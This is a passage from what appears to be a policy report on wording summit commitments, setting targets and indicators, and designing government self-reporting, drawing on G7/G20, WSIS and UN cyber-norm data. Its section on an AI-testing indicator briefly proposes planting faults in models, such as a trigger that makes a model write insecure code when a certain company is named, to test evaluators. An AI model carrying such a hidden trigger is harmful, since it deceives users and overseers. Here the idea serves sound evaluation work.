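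Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 54% chance means odds of 0.54/0.46, or 1.17. An earlier meeting of ministers multiplies these odds by 1.55, giving 1.82, which is a chance of 1.82/(1 + 1.82), or about 65%. A date multiplies the original odds by 0.60, giving 0.70, or a chance of about 41%. Someone who read +55% as a change in probability would expect an 84% chance after a ministerial meeting instead of 65%. Using 54% as the base is a simplification, because it is an average over commitments with and without each feature.

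All 20 G20 members sign the same text, so 20 assessments of one commitment test its wording only once. The 7,940 assessments therefore provide about 400 tests of wording, and the commitments come from far fewer summits.

In the G7 results, a ministerial meeting before the summit has a smaller effect of +30%, which would raise the 62% average to about 68%. The G7 effects that Rapson and Kirton show don't include dates or money. Apart from the subject of the promise, the largest G7 effect is +105%, for commitments that mention democracy or human rights. Adding the word "democracy" to a trade promise probably wouldn't get it kept. More likely, the G7 tends to mention democracy in promises its members already want to keep, and the same could be true of other features in the model.

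### Why promises with dates and money score worse

The negative results for dates and money seem to contradict the usual advice to be specific. An earlier article by the same two researchers, *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* (Kirton and Rapson, 2020), also found, across 5,407 assessments of 277 commitments, that compliance was about 15% lower for commitments with a date. Kirton and Rapson attribute this to dates making promises harder to keep, and they accept that leaders may want deadlines anyway.

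Leaders may attach dates and sums to tasks that are already expensive, such as financing climate projects, and leave them off promises to share information. In that case, a date would indicate that a promise is hard to keep without making it harder.

The date can also make the scoring stricter. Suppose a ministry connects 300 of a country's 400 unconnected schools in a year. If the leaders promised to "improve school internet access", an analyst would probably give +1. If they promised to connect every school before the next summit, the same work would earn 0. Rapson and Kirton's model predicts full compliance, so it would count that 0 as a failure.

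A funding target similarly makes a promise harder to keep. Under the manual's rules, a promise made in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025 requires $20 billion in the first year, and each member owes a share in proportion to the size of its economy. A government that raises half its share has missed the target despite the money it has spent.

A date could also do harm, for example if officials rush a programme or give up once they know they will be late. The G20 data can't separate this from the other two explanations. Researchers could partly separate them by rescoring dated promises with the date removed. If the gap disappeared, the date had only made the scoring stricter. If it remained, the promise was probably harder to begin with, or the date did do harm.

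### Short deadlines and named agents

Several studies suggest that it matters how far away a promise's deadline is. *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton and Cormier, 2015) recommended one-year timetables for climate promises, but its own new analysis did not test wording. The recommendation relied on earlier studies, in which timetables went with higher compliance among 42 finance and development commitments, and one-year timetables went with higher compliance among 30, and later 35, health commitments. The second health study also found that multi-year timetables went with lower compliance.

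Later results are mixed. *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts* (Bracht and Nguyen, 2018) found practically no effect from a one-year timetable. *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton, Warren and Rapson, 2021) reports higher compliance with G20 climate promises where the deadline was six months or less. However, researchers had assessed only 37 G20 climate promises, including those without deadlines.

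*G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) reports an average compliance score of +0.37, or about 69%, for 17 G20 commitments with a timeline. It counts 42 commitments with a numerical target but has scores for only two, which is too few to tell whether numerical targets help.

Bracht and Nguyen also used their regression to test whether it helps to name an agent, meaning a specific organisation, country or initiative that will carry out the work. They started with 151 commitments, but had 59 observations after transforming the data. A multi-year timetable went with scores about 0.27 lower on the scale from −1 to +1, and a named agent with scores about 0.20 lower, but combining the two had a large additional effect of +1.58.

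That figure can't be taken literally. The regression's baseline score is 0.54, so if the timetable variable runs from 0 to 1, a promise with both features would score 0.54 − 0.27 − 0.20 + 1.58 = 1.65, but the scale's maximum is 1. Estimates like this can arise when very few observations have both features.

The direction of the effect is still plausible, because a promise for 2030 may outlast the ministers who made it, and an organisation with staff and a mandate can keep working on it after they leave. This matters less for a one-year promise. There is therefore a fair reason to name who will carry out a long commitment, but the evidence is one small regression that produces an impossible prediction.

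### Firm verbs and ministers' meetings

Stronger language is the feature most consistently associated with higher compliance. Kirton and Rapson's 2020 article reports about 12% higher compliance for promises using verbs such as "pledge" than for those using verbs such as "support". On climate, Kirton and colleagues found a smaller gap in the G7, with 75% compliance for strongly worded promises and 72% for weaker ones. In the G20, seven strongly worded climate promises averaged 77%, about ten points above 14 weaker ones, although the paper's introduction states the opposite.

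Average compliance with the more ambitious promises from the G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, was about eight points higher than with the less ambitious ones, using the strength of the verb to measure ambition. The May 2026 manual shows a much bigger gap, 78% against 35%, because the Global Governance Program halved the scores of the weaker promises under a formula that gives less credit for easy commitments. Before halving, those scores averaged about 70%.

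The selection problem applies here too. Governments may accept "will" when they have already decided to act and insist on "support" when they haven't, so even a real gap doesn't show that verbs change behaviour. If governments do choose verbs this way, a chair who strengthens the verb late in negotiations will gain little unless their plans also change.

The results for ministers' meetings depend on the group and the model. The 2020 article found only about 4% higher compliance when G20 ministers met on the same subject. Kirton and Cormier found no benefit from G7 ministerial meetings alone. Where the G7 also had a formal accountability mechanism, each was associated with a rise of two or three percentage points. The estimate for sustainable development was 25 points, but statistically weak. The two all-subject models that included accountability mechanisms each explained less than 1% of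 the variation in compliance.

Ministerial meetings could plausibly help governments keep their summit promises. Kirton and Cormier cite the American scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter, who argued that simply holding a meeting makes people want a result to show for it. A meeting before the summit lets the responsible ministry object to a promise it can't carry out. A meeting afterwards gives officials a date by which someone will ask what they have done. But ministers meet most often on subjects their governments already care about, and finance ministers would probably coordinate in a crisis whatever the leaders had promised.

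### Digital promises

Digital promises have good compliance scores, especially in the G7. Rapson and Kirton estimate that the odds of compliance are 130% higher for digital promises in the G7, which would raise the 62% average to about 79%. For the G20, the odds are only 19% higher, which would raise the average from 54% to 58%, and they don't list digital policy among the subjects where compliance was more likely.

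The simple averages show the same pattern. G7 members averaged 85% compliance on 17 digital commitments, against 77% overall (Kirton, 2023, *Building on the 2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit's Economic Performance*). G20 members averaged 75% on 19 digital commitments, against 71% overall, in Kirton's 2026 figures. Those figures also list a reference to AI among the features associated with higher compliance on digital commitments, but the most recent ones assessed date from 2021, before chatbots made AI a major subject for leaders.

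Recent G7 results are also fairly high. The G7 Research Group reports that after the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, members fully met six of the 20 commitments assessed, including one on cyber security. *G7 France* reports that nearly half of the commitments made at Kananaskis in 2025 were on the digital economy, with an emphasis on AI and quantum technology. Members averaged 84% on the three quantum commitments assessed by December 2025.

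These scores may reflect the promises more than the summits. Governments were already spending on digital services and new technology for their own reasons, so many digital promises require little extra. Some are also very loosely worded. Almost any government with a cyber security budget could claim to have kept the promise leaders made at Hiroshima in 2023 to "seek to increase trust across our digital ecosystem" and counter authoritarian influence.

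### How well the features predict compliance

Rapson turned the statistical work into an online tool that forecasts whether each member will keep a promise. The Kirton paper on Hiroshima used it to estimate an 87% chance of full compliance with the pledge on digital trust. The inputs were the subject, the host country and the ministers' meetings. The vagueness of the text had no direct effect on the forecast.

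Other forecasts are odder. A Hiroshima promise on clean energy technology got 90%, while one on hydrogen markets got 81%. The only difference in the listed inputs is that the first, which promised a "just energy transition for workers", also counted as a reference to human rights.

Rapson and Kirton acknowledge that the features explain little. Together with economic conditions, they improve the model's fit by 7.3% for G7 compliance and 8.3% for the G20, compared with a forecast that gives every promise the same chance of being kept. These figures are McFadden's pseudo-R², which isn't strictly a share of variance. For the G20, a forecast of 54% for every promise gives the actual outcome a probability of about 50% on average (geometric mean), and the model raises this to about 53%.

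They also tested predictions on a holdout set, which is data kept back while building the model. A logistic regression, the simpler of their two methods, was right 67% of the time. Always guessing that a promise was met would be right about 62% of the time for the G7 and 54% for the G20. The model therefore improves on that guess by about five percentage points if the 67% refers to the G7 and 13 if it refers to the G20.

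Their second method, a random forest that combines the votes of 500 decision trees, did far better, with 88% accuracy for the G7 and 86% for the G20. Random forests can find combinations that a simple regression misses, such as a deadline that matters only for some subjects. But a jump from 67% to nearly 90% is large enough to raise a question about how the researchers divided the data.

Each G20 promise appears about 20 times, once for each member, with the same subject, wording and summit. If the researchers split the assessments at random, the random forest could predict that one member had kept a promise because the training data showed that 17 others had. With a fifth of the data held back for testing, the chance that all 19 other assessments of a promise were held back too would be 0.2 to the power of 19, or effectively zero.

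This shortcut would work well because members tend to keep or break the same promises. In the G7, Kirton and Cormier found that when one member complied, the others were 31 to 40 percentage points more likely to comply, depending on the country. Rapson and Kirton don't describe how they chose the holdout set, so they may have avoided the problem. If they didn't, 88% measures how well the forest fills gaps in the record of old promises, which is much easier than predicting whether members will keep new ones.

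A proper test would leave whole summits out of the training data. A model trained on results up to 2018 could forecast those from 2019 to 2021 without any data on how members handled those promises. The published forecasts for Hiroshima and for the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi offer another test, because the training data ended in 2021. Until the tool passes one of these tests, organisers shouldn't rely on it to choose wording or decide which governments need help.

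### Rewriting a vague AI pledge

T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised Brazil's 2024 G20 presidency, recommends firm verbs and actions that can produce results quickly. It would use targets and timetables only on subjects where they have previously been associated with higher compliance. One of its examples breaks up the G20's 2009 promise to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies, which leaders have repeated many times, by committing them to end subsidies for unabated coal within a year.

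A drafter could treat an AI pledge in the same way. Here is an invented one of a familiar kind:

"We recognise the importance of safe AI and support efforts to improve the testing of advanced systems with relevant partners."

A firmer version might read:

"Each of us will test at least three advanced AI models through our national AI safety institute before the next summit, publish the results and provide $10 million for this work. Our digital ministers will meet in six months to review progress."

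| Old wording | New wording | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "We recognise the importance of safe AI" | Deleted | Judgement. Coders wouldn't count it as a commitment, and it asks nobody to do anything. |
| "support efforts to improve" | "Each of us will" | Data, with modest support. Firm verbs usually go with higher scores, but governments may choose them for promises they already plan to keep. |
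| "the testing of advanced systems" | "test at least three advanced AI models" | Judgement. Outsiders can count to three, but Larionova and colleagues had scores for only two G20 promises with numerical targets. |
| "with relevant partners" | "through our national AI safety institute" | Judgement. Bracht and Nguyen found that a named agent helped only alongside a multi-year timetable. |
| No deadline | "before the next summit" | Mostly judgement. Some small studies favour short deadlines, but G20 promises with dates score worse overall. |
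| No report | "publish the results" | Mostly judgement. Four G20 promises with self-accountability mechanisms averaged 82%, which is encouraging but far too few. |
| No money | "provide $10 million for this work" | Judgement, against the G20 pattern. Testing costs money, and an amount lets others check whether a government has paid. |
| No meeting | "Our digital ministers will meet in six months" | Data, with moderate support in the G20 and weaker support in the G7. |

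Ideally, the same ministers should also meet before the summit to agree on the number of models and find the money. The pledge doesn't need to mention this meeting. Of the factors in the G20 table, this kind of preparation has the largest positive effect.

The new pledge would probably get a lower compliance score than the old one. Starting from the 54% average, a firm verb and a later ministerial meeting would raise the predicted chance of full compliance to about 71%. Adding a date and a sum of money would bring it down to about 39%. (This multiplies the four odds together, which assumes that the effects are independent.)

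A host who wants governments to test AI models should keep the deadline and the $10 million, even though deleting them would make a good score easier to get. Without them, a minister could give a speech about testing and claim to have kept the promise.

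## Setting targets and indicators

The ten WSIS targets for 2015 are a good case for studying targets and indicators, because UN agencies later tried to measure all ten.

### How the WSIS targets lost their dates

Three months before the Geneva summit, negotiators had a much firmer text. The draft of 17 September 2003, preserved in the Universal Postal Union's *Draft Plan of Action* (2003), called for connecting all universities by 2005, all secondary schools by 2010 and all primary schools by 2015. It also called for connecting hospitals by 2005 and health centres by 2010. Four days later, a new World Summit on the Information Society (2003) draft still covered all schools and hospitals, but the interim dates were in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators haven't agreed on.

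The version that governments adopted in December set a single deadline of 2015, with no interim dates. It also dropped "all" from most of the targets, so "all villages" became "villages", and removed a goal of wireless coverage for the world's whole population. In the World Summit on the Information Society's final text, the targets "may serve as global references", and countries "may" take them into account when setting their own.

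Some of the early dates were unrealistic, since many poor countries could not have connected every university and hospital within two years. But a deadline in 2005 or 2006 would have given somebody a reason to check progress early. Because the only deadline was 2015, no government could miss a target until twelve years had passed.

The choice of subjects was also rather haphazard. UN statisticians later wrote that they didn't know why the targets covered museums but not businesses. Post offices appear in the second September draft but not in the first. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail services, commented on the text between the two drafts, so lobbying may explain the addition.

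### Measuring the targets after the fact

The Plan of Action called for comparable statistics but put nobody in charge of collecting them. By contrast, the UN General Assembly asked for yearly progress reports on the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's main development targets for 2015, and a group of agencies and national statisticians met regularly from 2002 to prepare the data. Nobody made a global assessment of the WSIS targets until 2010, according to ITU's *Conclusions and way forward*, the last chapter of the 2014 final review.

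The job eventually went to the Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development. The Partnership's *Final WSIS Targets Review* (2014) lists 13 members, including ITU, the OECD, the World Bank, the European Union's statistical office and several UN bodies. The Partnership had presented a core list of indicators at the Tunis summit in November 2005, and ITU's *Core list of indicators* describes later additions on education and e-government. Countries that use the list count things like household internet access in the same way. But the list did not cover hospitals, libraries or the languages people use online, and several WSIS targets required data on these.

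In 2008 the UN's Economic and Social Council recommended that the Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development track the targets. ITU published a mid-term review in May 2010, and a task group then worked out definitions with the help of an online forum of 90 experts. The Partnership published the result, *Measuring the WSIS Targets*, in 2011, eight years after the summit and four years before the deadline. It contains 49 indicators for the ten targets and three more for a proposed target on businesses.

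The statisticians had to rewrite the targets, which "were not framed with measurement in mind". They restored the word "all". They dropped universities, colleges, cultural centres, local government departments and email addresses, and they read "villages" as the whole rural population, although countries define rural areas differently. They added "and make use of them" to the tenth target, which was that more than half the world's people should have ICTs within reach. The final review therefore judged governments partly against wording they had never adopted.

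Even a clear indicator can mislead when countries are organised differently. Suppose one country has ten large museums, nine of them online, and another has 100 museums, mostly tiny, with 39 online. The first scores 90% and the second 39%, although the second has more than four times as many museums online. For this reason, the Partnership recommended comparing institutions of similar size. In an earlier survey, Egypt reported 455 public research centres, while several countries reported fewer than five.

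### What the 2014 review found

The table summarises the results that ITU reported, with the targets in shortened form.

| Target for 2015 | Main findings | Problem with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Villages and community access points | Mobile signals were likely to reach all rural communities by 2015, but very few rural households in developing countries had internet access | Most of the least developed countries don't collect household data |
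| 2. Universities, colleges and schools | Nearly all schools in developed countries were online, while levels elsewhere varied widely | Few countries count radios and televisions in schools |
| 3. Scientific and research centres | Most countries with data had connected all their centres to broadband | Countries define research centres differently |
| 4. Libraries, cultural centres, museums, post offices and archives | In almost half the countries with data, all or nearly all public libraries had broadband | Only 30 countries reported on libraries and 19 on digitised archives |
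| 5. Health centres and hospitals | 79% of responding countries had connected at least three-quarters of their public hospitals | Only 33 countries responded, and no data were available on patient records |
| 6. Government departments | Every central government had a website by 2014 | Data were very limited for five of the seven indicators |
| 7. School curricula | In most countries, fewer than 10% of teachers had training to teach basic computer skills | No indicator measured the curricula |
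| 8. Television and radio for everyone | About 80% of households had a television in 2012, but only 35% in the least developed countries | Radio figures were missing for many developing countries |
| 9. All languages on the internet | The English share of Wikipedia articles fell from 46% in 2003 to 15% in 2013 | No reliable figures exist on the languages of users or web pages |
| 10. ICTs within reach of more than half the world's people | There was almost one mobile subscription per person, and almost 40% of people used the internet | Many countries had no figures on how many people used mobile phones |

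Whether the world met the tenth target depends on which wording is used. Mobile phones count under the original wording, so governments could claim to have met it well before 2015. But if the target means using the internet, the world was about ten percentage points short in 2013. ITU expected the share of people using the internet to come close to 50% by the end of 2014 if it kept growing at 3% a year, but even growth of three percentage points a year would have brought it only to about 43%.

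The health results show how little a percentage can mean when few countries answer. Of the 195 countries that received the Partnership's 2013 questionnaire, 59 replied, according to ITU's *Target 5* (2014), the chapter on health. Of these, 33 gave figures for hospitals, 23 for health centres and 13 for the use of computers to manage patient records. The review reported no result for patient records because it lacked an adequate data source.

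The 79% for hospitals means that 26 of the 33 countries with data had connected most of their hospitals. If none of the 162 countries without data had done so, the true share would be 13%, and if all of them had, it would be 96%. ITU suspected that countries with good results were more likely to respond, so the true share is probably below 79%. Hospitals were also the easier part of the target. El Salvador had connected all its public hospitals but only 12% of its health centres, and the figures for Mexico were 85% and 10%.

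Data were missing for the least developed countries on most of the 49 indicators. Meeting the targets would have required the most change in these countries, so the summit's effect is hardest to evaluate where it could have been largest.

### The review's explanation and its rules

ITU said the vagueness of the WSIS targets left room for interpretation and made it difficult to choose indicators. Before 2010, few policy-makers knew the targets existed. Negotiators hadn't involved statisticians in setting them, and many national statistical offices lacked the capacity to collect the data. Connecting schools, clinics and archives also involves several ministries, and the Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development's *WSIS follow-up* reports that many countries had nobody to coordinate the figures.

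Awareness of the ten targets was low, and a ministry can't have changed its plans because of a target it had never heard of, so commercial growth more likely explains most of the progress. Some telecommunications ministries may still have acted on the summit's general message without knowing the targets.

ITU recommended open consultation on future targets, endorsement by senior politicians, and a date and a measurable result for each target. Targets should cover areas that policy-makers have the tools to change. Each indicator should have an international organisation responsible for it, follow agreed statistical standards, and include separate figures for groups such as women and rural residents. Because technology changes quickly, governments should revise the targets about every five years.

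These rules would have prevented most of the problems with WSIS, but ITU's rule that targets be "ambitious but realistic", based on past and current trends, needs care. If internet use is at 40% and rising by three points a year, a target of 46% in two years is realistic but has no depth, because the world would get there anyway. A useful target would be above the trend.

If statisticians change an indicator every five years, nobody can use it to compare the end of a fifteen-year pledge with its beginning. A forum can avoid this by keeping a few basic measurements unchanged and adding new ones beside them.

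### When public ratings change policy

An indicator influences a government only through people's reactions to it. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) describes several ways a published rating might prompt a government to act. Campaigners and voters can use a bad rating against their leaders. The responsible minister or department may want to avoid embarrassment in the next rating. Investors, aid donors and other outsiders may also react, as they do to blacklists of countries that tolerate money laundering.

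Kelley and Simmons expect ratings to work best when a respected body publishes them regularly, covers many countries in the same way, and draws a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. They tested this idea on the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking, which began in 2001 with 79 countries and later covered almost every country. The report places each country in one of three tiers, and since 2004 it has also had a "watch list" just above the lowest tier.

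Their study covers 2000 to 2011 and includes 1,345 yearly country ratings. The outcome was whether a country had passed a law against all forms of trafficking, with minimum prison sentences. For countries without such a law, they used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how being in the report changed the chance of passing one in a given year. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass one as countries outside it. Countries on the watch list were also more likely to act.

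If a country outside the report has a 3% chance of passing the law each year, a ratio like this means a country in the report has a chance of about 11%. After five years, about 14% of the countries outside the report would have the law, compared with about 44% of those in it.

One objection is that the State Department may have picked countries that were about to act anyway. Kelley and Simmons found that the main predictors of a country's inclusion were how much information was available and how serious the trafficking was. Wealth, American aid, trade with the United States and the quality of the bureaucracy made no difference. This weakens the objection, but a country with good information on trafficking may also have had officials who were already working on the problem. Kelley and Simmons accept that their statistics can't settle the question of cause.

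A UN treaty protocol from 2000 also required its parties to outlaw trafficking. The study controls for whether a country had ratified the protocol, which a simple comparison over time can't do. Brookings' *Scorecard diplomacy*, a later commentary, claims that rating countries changes their behaviour and illustrates this with maps of trafficking laws from 2001 to 2014. But the maps would look much the same if the protocol had caused the change.

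A rating by a UN forum may achieve less, for two reasons. First, the ratings in the study came from the United States, a powerful country that from 2004 could cut aid to governments it rated poorly, although it rarely did. Second, the study measured laws, which a parliament can pass without the police enforcing them.

The WSIS indicators had few of the features that Kelley and Simmons consider important. Governments faced only two global reviews in twelve years, and no single minister was responsible for villages, hospitals and archives. The indicators would have had more force if someone had been accountable for meeting them. ITU's *Target 1* (2014) suggests that regulators could create this accountability by writing a required percentage of rural coverage into mobile operators' licences. Operators would then have a legal duty to reach a number that was only a "global reference" in the summit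 text.

### How indicators go wrong

Statisticians under pressure to report something tend to measure what is easy to count. The seventh WSIS target was to adapt school curricula to the information society. Its four indicators covered teachers' training and the use of computers and the internet in lessons. A country could score well on all four without changing its curriculum, and one that had rewritten its curriculum could still score badly.

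The World Health Organization, which wrote the health chapter, proposed using membership of its own HINARI programme as a substitute for the missing data on hospitals and clinics. HINARI gives health institutions in poorer countries cheap or free access to medical journals, and it only works with an internet connection. Its membership grew from 792 institutions in 2003 to 5,584 in 2013, and ITU called this a reliable measure of connectivity. It is a rather weak measure, because the sign-up form had no question about whether the institution was a hospital, a clinic or a research institute, and a clinic could have been online for years before it joined. Growth in membership also partly reflects how well the programme was advertised.

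Activity is even easier to count. ITU's *WSIS+20 Report* (2025) cites a database of more than 15,000 projects related to the summit. This is evidence of activity, but the database can include projects that organisations would have carried out without the summit.

Once an indicator matters to governments, some will try to raise their score without fixing the problem it measures. From 2003 the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports measured how easy it was to do things like register a company, and later ranked about 190 economies. Governments cared a great deal about this ranking. In 2012, for example, Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian government to raise the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

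A government could rise in the ranking without helping most businesses. The bank asked lawyers and other experts about a standard company in a country's largest business city, or in the two largest cities for the most populous countries. A government could speed up registration in those cities and change nothing elsewhere. Many of the reforms probably helped real companies too, but nobody could tell from the ranking alone whether a country had risen through useful reform or gaming.

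The World Bank discontinued its *Doing Business* ranking in September 2021 because of data manipulation inside the bank. It had suspended the reports in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior managers. The changes moved China from 85th to 78th place in the 2018 edition, at a time when the bank was asking its member governments for more capital.

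The risk of manipulated ratings arises whenever the organisation that publishes them wants something from the countries it rates. Kelley and Simmons found no general pattern of manipulation in the US human trafficking report, but they mention that the United States apparently moved Jordan to the watch list to speed up a delayed law. A forum can reduce the risk by publishing the raw answers and the formula, so outsiders can recalculate the results. It should also separate the people who handle the data from those who raise money from governments or negotiate with them.

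### Metrics in the 2025 WSIS review

In December 2025, governments reviewed the summit's results again and mostly left the choice of metrics for later. The resolution calls for new indicators of "meaningful connectivity" and digital development and for cooperation to close data gaps, according to WACC's *WSIS+20 Outcomes*, an AI-generated summary of the final draft. The UN agencies' road maps, due by 2027, may add some indicators.

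The summary also lists a commitment to connect every school to the internet by 2030. This improves on the 2003 school target because it specifies the technology and covers every school. It still needs a definition of a connected school, or schools that use the internet only for administration will again be counted as connected.

Meaningful connectivity is meant to address this problem by including the quality of access, as the 2014 review recommended. It will be harder to measure than the number of people online. Countries that couldn't supply data on basic access in 2013 may struggle to report speed, cost and skills, so the agencies would be wise to start with a few indicators and pay for surveys in the poorest countries.

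### An indicator for testing AI models

Suppose 40 governments pledge at an AI summit to be able to test advanced models by 2030. A good indicator would be whether each government's team can find problems in a model. This would be better than the number of governments with an AI testing institute, though that number would be easier to collect.

Independent organisers could run a yearly exercise for this purpose. They would plant 20 faults in a set of advanced models. One fault might be a tendency to write insecure code whenever a request names a certain company. Each team would have four weeks to find the faults, without knowing what they were or which models had them. The table compares the two indicators using invented figures.

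| | Weak indicator | Better indicator |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Number of governments with an AI testing institute | Share of planted faults that a government's team finds in four weeks |
| Baseline | 12 of 40 governments on the day of the pledge | 6 of 20 faults for the average team, in an exercise within six months of the pledge |
| Data source | Governments' own reports | The organisers' list of faults and each team's answers, both published afterwards |
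| Likely gaming | Renaming an existing office, or opening an institute with two staff | Preparing only for last year's faults, borrowing outside experts for the month, or reporting dozens of guesses |
| Possible defence | A minimum budget and number of staff, which a government can also meet on paper | New faults every year, a check on who took part, and a limit on false alarms |

The limit on false alarms matters because a team can find more of the planted faults than its rival and still be wrong in most of its reports. If one team reports 15 faults, of which 12 are real, and another reports 70, of which 14 are real, the first has found 60% of the planted faults and the second 70%. But 80% of the second team's reports are wrong, compared with 20% of the first's, and a ministry that relied on the second team's reports would waste most of its time. If the organisers disqualify any team with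 more than a quarter of its reports wrong, the first team passes and the second fails.

The exercise needed to measure this indicator would be expensive, and small countries might not have enough specialists to enter. If they stayed away, the results, like the WSIS data, would include the least information about the governments that need the most help. Neighbouring countries could enter joint teams, provided that each country could call on the team when it needed a model tested.

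The exercise measures testers' skill but not their access to models. A government may have excellent testers and still be unable to examine a new model because the company won't share it. The organisers should therefore publish a second figure, the share of the year's major models that each government's team received before release. Companies could game this figure by handing over a weaker version or allowing only two days for testing, so a model should count only if the team had the release version for an agreed minimum time.

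## Requiring governments to report

Forums get much of their information about whether governments keep their promises from the governments themselves. WSIS, the UN's cyber talks and UNESCO have all asked for reports of some kind, and what they learn depends largely on five choices.

### Five choices

| Choice | Lighter option | Heavier option |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | One ministry writes the report. This is quick, but the ministry may know only its own programmes. | Other ministries, companies and campaigners contribute too. Conflicting accounts expose weak claims, but somebody has to coordinate them. |
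| How often | Every five or ten years. This costs little, but missed deadlines come to light late, when the officials responsible may have left. | Every year. Problems show up early, but small ministries lose staff time and may have little new to report. |
| Form | Free text. Governments can explain their circumstances and also leave out whatever they like. | Fixed questions. Readers can compare countries and see gaps, but experts must draft questions that suit very different countries. |
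| Publication | Private. Officials may admit more, but voters and journalists can't use the answers. | Public. Outsiders can check the claims, so officials write more cautiously. |
| Who reads it | A secretariat files or summarises the reports. It learns what governments chose to write. | Experts question each government and return to the same points next time. This tests the answers but needs money and staff. |

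Asking fixed questions is probably the easiest improvement. When a forum asks a ministry to describe its progress on connecting schools, the ministry can write about a new computer room in the capital. If the forum instead asks for the share of primary schools whose pupils use the internet in lessons, the ministry has to give a number or leave a blank, and readers can learn from a blank too.

A government that lacks engineers may admit this privately to get help but hide it in a public report that its opponents will read. A forum could publish what each government has done and share requests for help only with donors, though some governments might then present every failure as a request for help.

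### WSIS: many contributions, few checks

CSTD has reviewed WSIS every year since 2005, but it relies on voluntary contributions from individual countries. UNCTAD organised the twenty-year review by subject, with chapters on digital inclusion and human rights, among others. This helps readers follow a subject across the world but makes it hard to tell whether a particular government kept its commitments.

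The questionnaire for that review had the same limitation. According to UNCTAD's *World Summit on the Information Society*, anyone with a stake in WSIS could answer, and participants addressed the issues they considered most important. The total of more than 180 replies includes those from international organisations, business associations, campaign groups and research institutes as well as governments. If a third of the replies had come from governments, for example, about 60 of the UN's 193 members would have answered.

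Before the 2025 review, ITU separately "encouraged" governments and other groups to submit accounts of their work since the summit. Its *20-Year Reports on the Implementation of WSIS Outcomes* does not state how many reports it received or describe a procedure for checking them. The clearest response rate for WSIS is from 2013, when 59 of 195 countries answered the statisticians' questionnaire on the targets.

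The version of ITU's *20-Year Reporting Template* for companies, campaigners, academics and international organisations has boxes for achievements, challenges and future priorities under each of the eleven Action Lines. It has the same three boxes for each of eight uses of technology, such as e-health and e-agriculture, making 57 in total. It also asks for "success stories" for each Action Line. A later part asks about barriers, so respondents can report bad news too.

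But respondents choose their own indicators of progress, and the template has no question about promises they failed to keep. Organisations describe how they have included WSIS mandates in their wider goals, but not what they would have done without them. A phone company could list every network it has built since 2005, including those it built purely for profit. The summit's voluntary stocktaking database has the same weakness.

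### The cyber norms: good questions, optional answers

In April 2020, Australia and a group of other countries from several regions proposed a better questionnaire on the eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published it in the *Joint Proposal* (2020). For each norm, governments would report the steps they had taken, with links to public information, and any barriers or gaps in capacity they had found. They could complete the whole questionnaire every three years or one of its four parts each year. The Secretary-General would compile the answers, and regional organisations and others could use them to plan training and aid.

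In 2021, governments accepted a less demanding version. *Background to UN discussions on responsible state behaviour*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes the agreed text, under which states could use the survey "on a voluntary basis" and "may also wish" to use it to structure what they send the Secretary-General. UNIDIR launched the survey in 2022. Under the instructions in its *National Survey of Implementation* (2022), every question is optional, governments decide whether to publish their answers, and UNIDIR doesn't edit them.

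The survey's response rate does not appear to be public. Counting the published answers would not reveal it, because a government can complete the survey without publishing its answers. This is a serious gap in a system meant to show who has put the norms into practice.

Governments disagreed about the survey's value. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) reports that the survey had support from every region during the UN working group of 2021–2025, and that South Korea and Ghana said it had helped them make policy at home. Russia and Iran opposed tools for implementing the existing norms, and the group's final report doesn't explicitly mention the survey. The chair drafted a separate checklist of practical actions, which remained unfinished.

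The argument was partly about the norms themselves. Russia, Iran and some others wanted a legally binding agreement, while most of the governments that spoke preferred to put the existing voluntary norms into practice. A government that wants a treaty has little reason to help with a survey that treats voluntary norms as the settled standard.

Self-reporting also suits some norms much better than others. Under one norm, governments should protect their own critical infrastructure, and a ministry can respond by citing a law or a new security agency. They also should not damage other countries' infrastructure, but a government that has secretly attacked a power grid won't report it. Russia submitted a review of how its legislation matched the norms, but such a review can't show who was right when governments on opposing sides, including Ukraine and Russia, cited cyber operations in armed conflicts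 as breaches. This fits the complaint by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, that the norms lack "enforceability or meaningful accountability".

UNIDIR partly makes up for missing survey answers by profiling all 193 UN members, using official public sources as well as material that governments submit (*Cyber Policy Portal Factsheet*, 2024). A government that ignores the survey therefore still has a profile. But official sources won't reveal secret operations, and they reveal least about governments that publish little.

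The contact directory, which lists the officials whom governments can reach during a serious cyber incident, is easier to test. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) reports that 92 governments, or about 48% of UN members, had nominated contacts by the directory's launch on 9 May 2024. UN staff email the contacts and ask them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. They ran the first of these "ping tests" in June 2024 and the first simulation exercise in March 2025, and the working group's final report calls for more of both.

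A ping test has an advantage over any written report because the secretariat observes the result itself. It can count replies, name the countries that didn't answer and repeat the test six months later. But answering a routine email is much easier than calling a rival during an attack. Argentina made a similar point in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, when it said the directory's success would depend on whether states trusted it enough to use it when they needed it. The European Union, in EEAS's *EU Statement*, called the directory a voluntary tool that should not replace existing channels.

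That was the first substantive session of the permanent body that replaced the working group. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security advances work, shifts focus to implementation* reports that governments have also set up two thematic groups, one on security problems and one on building capacity. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes that only governments may negotiate and make decisions. Because the body is permanent, its members could ask for answers regularly and follow up on gaps. They would first have to agree to do so, and the governments that opposed the survey are still members.

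### UNESCO: reports and readiness assessments

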